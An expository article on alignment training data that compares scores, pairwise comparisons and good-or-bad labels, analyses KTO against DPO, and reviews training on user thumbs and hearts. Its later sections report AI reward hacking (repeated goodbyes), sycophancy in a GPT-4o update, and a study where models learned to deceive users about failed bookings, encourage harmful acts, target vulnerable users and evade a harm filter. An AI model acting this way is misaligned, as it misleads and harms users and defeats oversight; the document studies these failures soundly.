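In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers for helpfulness on HelpSteer2's five-step scale and then chose the better one. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid. When two answers had the same score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases. Good-or-bad labels made by applying a threshold to the scores would lose all of these preferences, because answers with equal scores get the same label.

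The two kinds of data were about equally useful for training a reward model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, a model trained on the helpfulness scores got 93.0 percent right, and models trained on the comparisons got between 91.5 and 92.7 percent. Training on the scores and then on the comparisons gave 93.7 percent, so each kind of data may contain a little information that the other lacks.

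### Raters with different standards

Suppose four answers to a prompt have qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. A lenient rater approves of anything above 3, and a strict rater approves only of answers above 7.

| Quality of the answer | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bad | Bad |
| 4 | Good | Bad |
| 6 | Good | Bad |
| 8 | Good | Good |

The raters agree on all six comparisons but give conflicting labels to two of the four answers. If the lenient rater sees only the answer of quality 4 and the strict rater sees only the answer of quality 6, the worse answer is labeled good and the better one bad. KTO would then raise the probability of the worse answer and lower that of the better one.

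*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) treats an annotator's judgement of an answer as its true reward plus a personal bias. A bias that is the same for both answers, such as general strictness, cancels in a comparison, much as the prompt offset does in DPO, but remains in a single label.

The difficulty of the prompt also affects labels. A rater who applies one standard everywhere will label most answers to hard prompts bad, while a rater who expects less on hard prompts may approve answers of a quality they would reject on easy ones. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem, but it also hides how badly the model does on hard prompts.

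We can recover an answer's grade if many raters label it. If raters' thresholds for calling an answer good are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 60 percent of them will label an answer of quality 6 good, and 40 percent will label an answer of quality 4 good. But an unpaired dataset often has only one label per answer, so the policy has to average over similar answers instead.

Numeric scores keep more information than labels even when nobody knows how strict each rater is. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) considers two raters who each score one of two items, assigned at random. Suppose that as quality goes from 0 to 10, the lenient rater's scores rise evenly from 0.6 to 1 and the strict rater's from 0 to 0.4. For the answers of quality 4 and 6, the scores are 0.84 and 0.16 if the lenient rater gets the better answer, and 0.76 and 0.24 if the lenient rater gets the worse. The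 better answer gets the higher score only in the first case, where the gap is larger.

Wang and Shah prove that one can always beat a coin flip by choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. One of their formulas gives a 51.6 percent chance of being right here. In the table, the lenient rater's label is "good" and the strict rater's is "bad" in both cases, so no method using these labels can beat a coin flip.

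### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) shows that people make different errors when they compare than when they score. Scores therefore don't necessarily contain as much information as comparisons, even though anyone can turn two scores into a comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned each worker to give scores or make comparisons. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

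The table gives the figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer version of this work. For the last two tasks, which have no correct answer, the error is the rate at which workers disagreed.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
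| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing items reduced errors on six of the seven tasks. It made little difference on the two that involved judging text (spelling mistakes and taglines), which are the closest to rating a chatbot's answers. The time savings may also be misleading, because the comparison version showed the same items in pairs. If each item appeared only once, workers made half as many judgements and spent at least as long on most of them.

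Shah and colleagues also work out in theory when each method is more accurate. They assume that every item has a true quality between −B and B, and that each judgement adds normally distributed noise. The noise has standard deviation s for a score and c for a comparison. With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the best achievable squared error per item, in the worst case, is

s² · d/n

for scores. For comparisons it lies between

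0.0008 · κ · c² · d/n and (5/κ²) · c² · d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/c) · (1 − Φ(2B/c)), and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Both errors depend on d and n in the same way, so which method wins depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the amount of data.

The bounds are too loose to show which method is better in most real cases. If c = 2B, for example, κ is 0.133. Comparing is then guaranteed to be better only if scores are about 17 times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring is guaranteed to be better only if scores are about a hundredth as noisy as comparisons. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

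Comparisons are not always less noisy than judgements of single outputs. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose the better of two. Choosing between two raised agreement between translators only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that five-point ratings of translations were about as reliable as comparisons and easier for a model to learn from. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), agreement was higher for the ratings (0.51) than for the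 comparisons (0.39) after unreliable judgements were removed.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) reach a matching theoretical result in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. Comparisons lead to a better policy when ratings are strongly biased, but have no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and noisy.

### What a fixed annotation budget buys

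Shah and colleagues' theory covers numeric scores, but a similar calculation works for good-or-bad labels. Suppose a developer wants to use n judgements to measure the gap in quality between two answers that are nearly equally good. Each assessment of an answer has a random error with standard deviation s, and a rater who compares two answers makes one such error on each. For large n, the variance of the estimated gap is s²/n times the number in the table.

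| Type of judgement | Variance of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | 3.1 |
| Numeric scores | 4.0 |
| Labels, both answers at the threshold | 6.3 |
| Labels, both answers at the average threshold, thresholds vary between raters by s | 12.6 |
| Labels, both answers 2s above the threshold | 30.5 |

At best, one comparison is worth two labels. But a comparison requires reading two answers, so if reading takes nearly all of the time, the two methods do equally well on a fixed budget. Comparisons do better when raters differ in strictness. They also do better when both answers are clearly acceptable, because almost every label is then "good" whichever answer is better. This calculation leaves out the main advantage of labels, which is that they show whether an answer is acceptable at all.

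The time a judgment takes depends on how long people need to view or read each item. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people needed 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. Expert annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had median times of 12 to 46 seconds per painting and 21 to 28 seconds per pair. For image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings, partly because people spent much of the time reading.

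Reading matters even more for long chatbot answers. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds on average to choose between two answers. If labelling a single answer takes half as long, 100 hours of work produces about 860 comparisons or 1,720 labels, the two-to-one ratio at which the two methods tie. The factor of two is a guess, because none of these studies timed a simple good-or-bad label on a chatbot's answer.

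### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that comparisons leave out something that matters to people. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues showed that such functions can't be distinguished using comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model trained on comparisons as "not an absolute measurement device".

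Under the theorem, the two functions also assign different values to the answers if the reference point z0 stays fixed. An example is adding 3 to the rewards of both answers to a prompt, with β = 1 and z0 = 0.

| | Rewards of 1 and −1 | Rewards of 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater prefers the better answer | 88% | 88% |
| Value of the better answer, σ(R − z0) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Value of the worse answer, σ(R − z0) | 0.27 | 0.88 |

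With the lower rewards, one answer is a gain and the other is a loss, while with the higher rewards both are gains. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases, but labels from a rater with a fixed threshold at zero can.

The result depends entirely on the reference point being fixed. KTO defines z0 as an average over the policy's answers. With these rewards, that average would also rise by 3, and the values would stay the same. The theorem therefore applies to people who judge answers by an outside standard, whereas the assumption in KTO is that people judge them against what the model usually writes.

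The theorem also gives no reason to prefer KTO's loss when the labels come from splitting pairs, because those labels contain no information about the level of the rewards either. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. This is unconvincing, because the human judges also chose between two replies, and adding the same constant to both rewards would not change their choice.

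### Raters who contradict each other

Theorem 4.3 deals with raters who disagree about two answers, a and b. Suppose a share p of them prefers a, and p is more than half. The DPO loss is lowest when

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)

The policy can therefore still favour b, the minority's choice, if the reference model favours b strongly enough. The threshold depends on β. If 60 percent of raters prefer a, then p/(1 − p) is 1.5. At β = 1, DPO's best policy favours b whenever the reference model makes b more than 1.5 times as likely as a. At β = 0.1, the usual setting, the reference model must make b more than 1.5^10, or about 57.7, times as likely as a.

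Suppose a and b are the only possible answers, and the reference model is three times as likely to give b. Under DPO's best policy, the probability of a is then 33 percent at β = 1 and 95 percent at the usual setting of β = 0.1, where the problem mostly disappears.

Another reply is that DPO is doing exactly what the KL-regularized objective requires. A 60:40 split implies a reward gap of only 0.41, which at β = 1 is too small to justify a large move away from the reference model. A developer who wants the majority's choice to be the more likely output can lower β.

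For KTO, the revised theorem covers only the direction of an update. With equal weights on good and bad answers, each update makes a more likely relative to b. DPO's first update does the same, because training starts with no gap between the implied rewards and the loss is lowest at a positive gap. But DPO stops at a definite ratio, while KTO in this two-answer example keeps moving towards a indefinitely, though ever more slowly as the sigmoid flattens.

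If KTO trained long enough, a 51:49 split in preference for output a over output b would lead to the same policy as a 99:1 split. This may be undesirable when the minority has a legitimate difference in taste. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. The result also depends on the weights given to desirable examples (λ_D) and undesirable examples (λ_U). With λ_D = 1.5 and λ_U = 1, the upward and downward pushes on the probability of b cancel at a 60:40 split, so training raises the probability of a without directly lowering that of b.

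The theorem assumes that every comparison becomes one good and one bad label. If raters labelled the answers separately, they might all find both acceptable. KTO would then raise the probability of both answers without learning which one most people prefer.

### Converting one kind of feedback into another

Labelling the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad causes more errors as models improve. Suppose 80 percent of answers are acceptable, and the two answers in each pair are independent. Both answers are then acceptable in 64 percent of pairs, so 64 percent of the answers labelled bad are acceptable. If half of all answers are acceptable, the figure is 25 percent. When both answers in a pair are unacceptable, this method wrongly labels the better one good.

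These labels are wrong about whether an answer is acceptable, but they can still push the policy in the right direction. As the example with rewards of 1 and 2 showed, the best policy may lower the probability of an acceptable answer when a better one is available. A label from a split pair reflects a comparison with an alternative, which may partly explain why KTO works well on such data. Sun and colleagues similarly got good results from reward models trained as ordinary classifiers on preference data. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly.

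Converting labels into pairs loses data. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that two labels on the same prompt give a comparison only when they differ. If 80 percent of answers to a prompt are good, two random answers have different labels 32 percent of the time. If only 5 percent are good, that falls to less than 10 percent.

Converting ratings to good-or-bad labels with a threshold discards the finer grades, and converting them to pairs discards the size of the gap between the two ratings. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that pairs made from ratings were relatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry reward models. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) proposes checking converted ratings by measuring how often they agree with comparisons that people make directly.

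For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest keeping some of the information in the grades by giving more weight to answers with extreme scores. An answer just below the threshold would then count as bad but have little effect on training.

### Choosing between KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for feedback that already consists of good-or-bad labels, especially when one label is much more common than the other. This is sound advice because DPO needs pairs, and making pairs from such feedback could discard most of the data.

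For paired data, *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends KTO unless the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, in which case it recommends DPO because KTO might underfit. Real comparisons can be noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. But the KTO paper's Theorem 4.3 is weak support for choosing KTO, because at β = 0.1 DPO favours the minority's answer only if the majority is very narrow or the reference model strongly favours that answer. A better reason is that KTO's sigmoid tolerates random label errors. But splitting pairs into separate good and bad labels also adds errors that are not random, since they fall on the weaker of two good answers and the better of two bad ones.

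This advice is for developers who already have their data. Those still planning to collect it could ask annotators to compare two answers and also label each one good or bad. Adding the labels should take little time once someone has read both answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking the good and bad passages in both answers took 9 percent longer than the comparison alone. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters took an average of 79 seconds to score two text answers from 1 to 100 and then compare them.

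## Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from real users

A major argument for unpaired methods is that chatbot feedback buttons produce unpaired labels, but most published experiments take their labels from hired annotators, test suites or other language models. Companies rarely publish what happens when they train on their own users' ratings. Meta and OpenAI have each described a case, and both used the ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning instead of using KTO. Two academic studies used KTO, one with labels inferred from users' follow-up messages and the other with simulated users.

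### Who rates, and how often

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). If every other answer counted as bad, KTO's rule for class weights would give each hearted answer 1,000 to 1,500 times the weight of each other answer. But a missing heart is weak evidence that an answer is bad, because users don't heart most good answers either. These data are closer to the mix of known positives and unlabelled examples that C-BPO was designed for.

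The hearts also cluster in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot, and users often add one to end a conversation warmly. The density-ratio correction can balance the topics of good and bad examples, but it can't supply ratings for topics that people rarely rate.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It warns that these conversations differ from ordinary traffic and may be problematic more often. Selection can also change over time. For example, as models improve, fewer people have simple failures to complain about, so emotional conversations may make up a growing share of the ratings even if people use the assistant as before.

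Follow-up messages are a more plentiful source, since a user who writes "that's wrong" has in effect given a thumbs-down. *WildReward* (2026) examines 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82 percent contained no explicit feedback and 17 percent were negative, leaving about 1 percent for praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' messages late in a conversation, but they used a broader definition that also counts rephrasing a request or asking for missing details as negative feedback. They also found that praise was rare.

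### How well feedback tracks quality

Users can only rate what they notice. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (2026) sorts failed conversations by whether the failure was visible, and concludes that standard quality signals are badly inadequate. Similarly, in Meta's data, a model trained to predict hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, although Meta's researchers noticed that users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct.

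Even outside observers struggle to judge whether a conversation went well. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT use, reports that agreement between annotators was only 0.13, not much better than chance. Liu, Zhang and Choi found much higher agreement (0.70) on the narrower question of whether a message contained feedback. People can therefore recognize a complaint fairly easily, but the complaint may still be unfair.

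Some complaints are clearly undeserved, such as the cases in *WildReward* where a user objected after a model correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users also tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. Some of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise as encouragement. This probably affects few labels overall, since refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers and were about as common among praised answers as among criticized ones. But the affected labels concern the behaviour that safety training is meant to preserve.

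Liu, Zhang and Choi also ran KTO on this feedback, treating answers that drew praise as good and answers that drew complaints as bad. The feedback came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a set of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini write new answers to randomly chosen prompts and trained on those answers with SFT. GPT-4 scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

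| Training | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT on new answers, WildChat prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |

KTO improved Mistral, which started from very low scores, but it barely changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and lowered it on WildBench. SFT did better than KTO, but it trained on answers from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that SFT is the better method. The labels were also poor, because GPT-4o mini often misidentified feedback. In a test on fully annotated conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages with feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. The unreliable gains are still a useful warning,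 because few experiments have tested KTO on unpaired signals from real users.

More detailed feedback did not solve the problem. GPT-4o mini rewrote the criticized answers to address the user's complaint, and also wrote answers without seeing the complaint. For both models and both sources, SFT on the rewritten answers led to lower WildBench scores than SFT on the others. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

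The choice of signal affects what a model learns. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), chatbot responses selected as likely to get a reply were the most controversial, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. Selecting for joyful and long replies instead cut the share of controversial messages to 8.5 percent, from 17 percent for the baseline.

### Meta's live test with hearts

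Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would return. New users whose share of hearted answers was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to come back.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They started from Llama 3 8B and trained it on a million examples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a classifier. Each example contained an answer, up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They oversampled hearted answers to raise their share of the data from 0.1 to 10 percent. This multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, which adds a constant of about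 4.7 to the ideal classifier's logit and doesn't change how it ranks answers. Given one hearted and one unhearted answer, the trained model scored the hearted one higher 85 percent of the time.

P[Love] also predicted how users would react to new chatbots. Across ten earlier versions that Meta had tested on users, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation didn't show that the score would stay reliable once a model was trained to increase it.

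To test that, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B by reinforcement learning. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the best one, with the usual KL penalty. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

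| | No weight on P[Love] | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is real but small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one person can send many.

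The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart, as people often react at the end of a conversation. With a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye in answer after answer, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

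Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". In their own results, though, the version with the 28 percent gain had clearly lower helpfulness scores. They report a 16 percent drop, but that percentage has no clear meaning because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't fix the zero point of its scores.

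P[Love] also tended to penalize correct refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

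OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison without the thumbs reward. User ratings therefore plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but this case doesn't show by how much. OpenAI's account doesn't mention KTO, so the case isn't evidence about that method.

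OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The user trial was unlikely to correct for a reward based on approval, because it also measured approval.

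Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good. It had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

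Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far a model might go to get users' approval. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with KTO in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations were labeled good and the lowest-rated sixteenth were labeled bad, so 160 conversations gave 10 examples of each. The updated model then started the next round.

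These labels are a rough substitute for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues used them because language models were very bad at imitating people who rate only occasionally. Choosing the most extreme ratings can also overrepresent a small group of users. If 2 percent of users gave those ratings, they could supply up to 32 percent of the good or bad examples.

There were four kinds of conversation:

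- In therapy-like chats, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drinking, gambling or theft. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool always failed, but they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
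- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to play down the risks and made them much more likely to do it.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had been through safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

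In the therapy experiments, even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them and give them such advice while giving everyone else normal advice. These users were first described as gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned just as well when the only clue was a favourite colour. When the opening message contained no clue, the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded harmful advice and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

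Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training set, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- They had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. They tested several versions of this filter, and it often helped, but none was best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about success, and the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political chats, it still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

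Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

These results show what the incentive can produce, but not how often it would do so in practice. In the action-advice task, the simulation made harmful choices lead to good experiences, and so to better ratings, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the 2 percent result makes this matter less, because only a small minority of real users would need to behave this way.

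Later evidence from real people supports part of the argument. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. Conversations in all three categories got thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had already come to believe something false as a result also gave thumbs-up more often than average, but those who had acted on the assistant's advice or messages in ways they seemed to regret did so far less often. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. The study also didn't test whether training on the ratings made Claude behave this way.

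### Faults of the label and faults of the loss

A thumbs-up records whether someone approved of an answer when they rated it, not whether the answer was good for them, and no choice of loss can change that. Williams and colleagues first ran SFT on the highest-rated conversations, without bad examples or the KTO loss. This was slower and less reliable than KTO but led to similar behaviour. They conclude that imperfect feedback, rather than KTO, causes the manipulation, and they expect stronger training methods to make it more effective.

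KTO's tolerance for wrong labels doesn't protect against this. A share ε of wrong labels multiplies its gradient by 1 − 2ε, which reverses the direction once most labels are wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the labels from most users are wrong, but a vulnerable 2 percent of users reward harmful advice nine times out of ten. The factor 1 − 2ε is then 0.9 for the majority and −0.8 for the minority. Across all users it averages

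0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × (−0.8) = 0.866

The policy therefore learns to give good advice to everyone unless it can tell the groups apart, in which case it gets a lower loss by giving harmful advice to the minority. A model can learn to target people this way without anyone intending it, and personal information in the prompt makes this easier because it helps the model tell the groups apart.

Other losses have the same weakness. With these labels, BCO's cross-entropy is lowest when good advice has a scaled reward 2.9 above δ for the majority and 2.2 below it for the minority. DRO fits the average label for each kind of prompt and answer, so if it can distinguish the two groups, it also learns opposite preferences from them.

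Some problems with user feedback depend on the training method, including how it handles rare hearts, unmarked answers and random misclicks. Meta's goodbye problem is partly a credit assignment problem, since users may have given the heart for the whole conversation, but the label went to the last message. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two rewards.

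A separate reward model also lets developers adjust the weight of user feedback relative to other rewards, a control that KTO lacks. Meta lowered the weight on P[Love] to 0.1 and kept the other rewards, which reduced the repeated goodbyes. With KTO on thumbs data alone, the only other influence on the policy is the reference model. Developers can mix in other labelled data, but this did little when Williams and colleagues tried it.

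Training once on an old log should make the policy less likely to game user ratings than training in repeated rounds, because it gets no feedback on new tactics. But it can still learn whatever flattery users rewarded in the log.

### Would paired votes help?

Users can also vote between two answers shown side by side. As with hired raters, this removes the effect of differences in how strict people are. It also removes much of the effect of the user's mood, the topic and the rest of the conversation, because these are the same for both answers.

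Asking users to compare two answers doesn't help when they can't see a problem or wrongly approve of it. Shown "your flight is booked" and "the booking failed", someone who can't see the error will probably choose the first. If the vulnerable users in the example above chose the harmful answer nine times out of ten, DPO would learn a gap of 2.2 in its favour, as long as the policy could recognize those users. OpenAI's trial also suggests that comparisons aren't a reliable safeguard. Its user tests normally include side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs, and the overall results for the sycophantic update still looked good.

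Selection bias also remains. The LMSYS data comes from a site built for comparing chatbots, and its praised prompts included many jailbreak attempts. Comparing answers also takes more effort than tapping a thumb, so voters may be even less typical of users.

Han and colleagues also tested how much accuracy reward models lose without paired answers. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, once with both answers from each pair and once with a single answer chosen at random. The model trained on single answers was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred answer, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The labels still came from hired annotators' comparisons, so the test isolates the effect of the data's format. The small loss suggests that a developer with user ratings should worry more about what people approve of than about whether the answers come in pairs.

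Preference models used for training can also fail to deter harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that would undermine the user's own judgement, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers changed the rate of such answers little. That is better than the bias in raw thumbs, but another part of training still has to solve the problem.

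Asking users for a rating later might help more than asking them to compare responses. People who regretted acting on Claude's advice gave it worse ratings, so a delayed question could catch some harm that an immediate thumbs-up misses. It would still miss some, because people who had come to believe something false still approved of the conversation. *Constraining Participation* (2024) recommends that companies discuss with the public what language models should be for, instead of only fitting the models' outputs to users' preferences.
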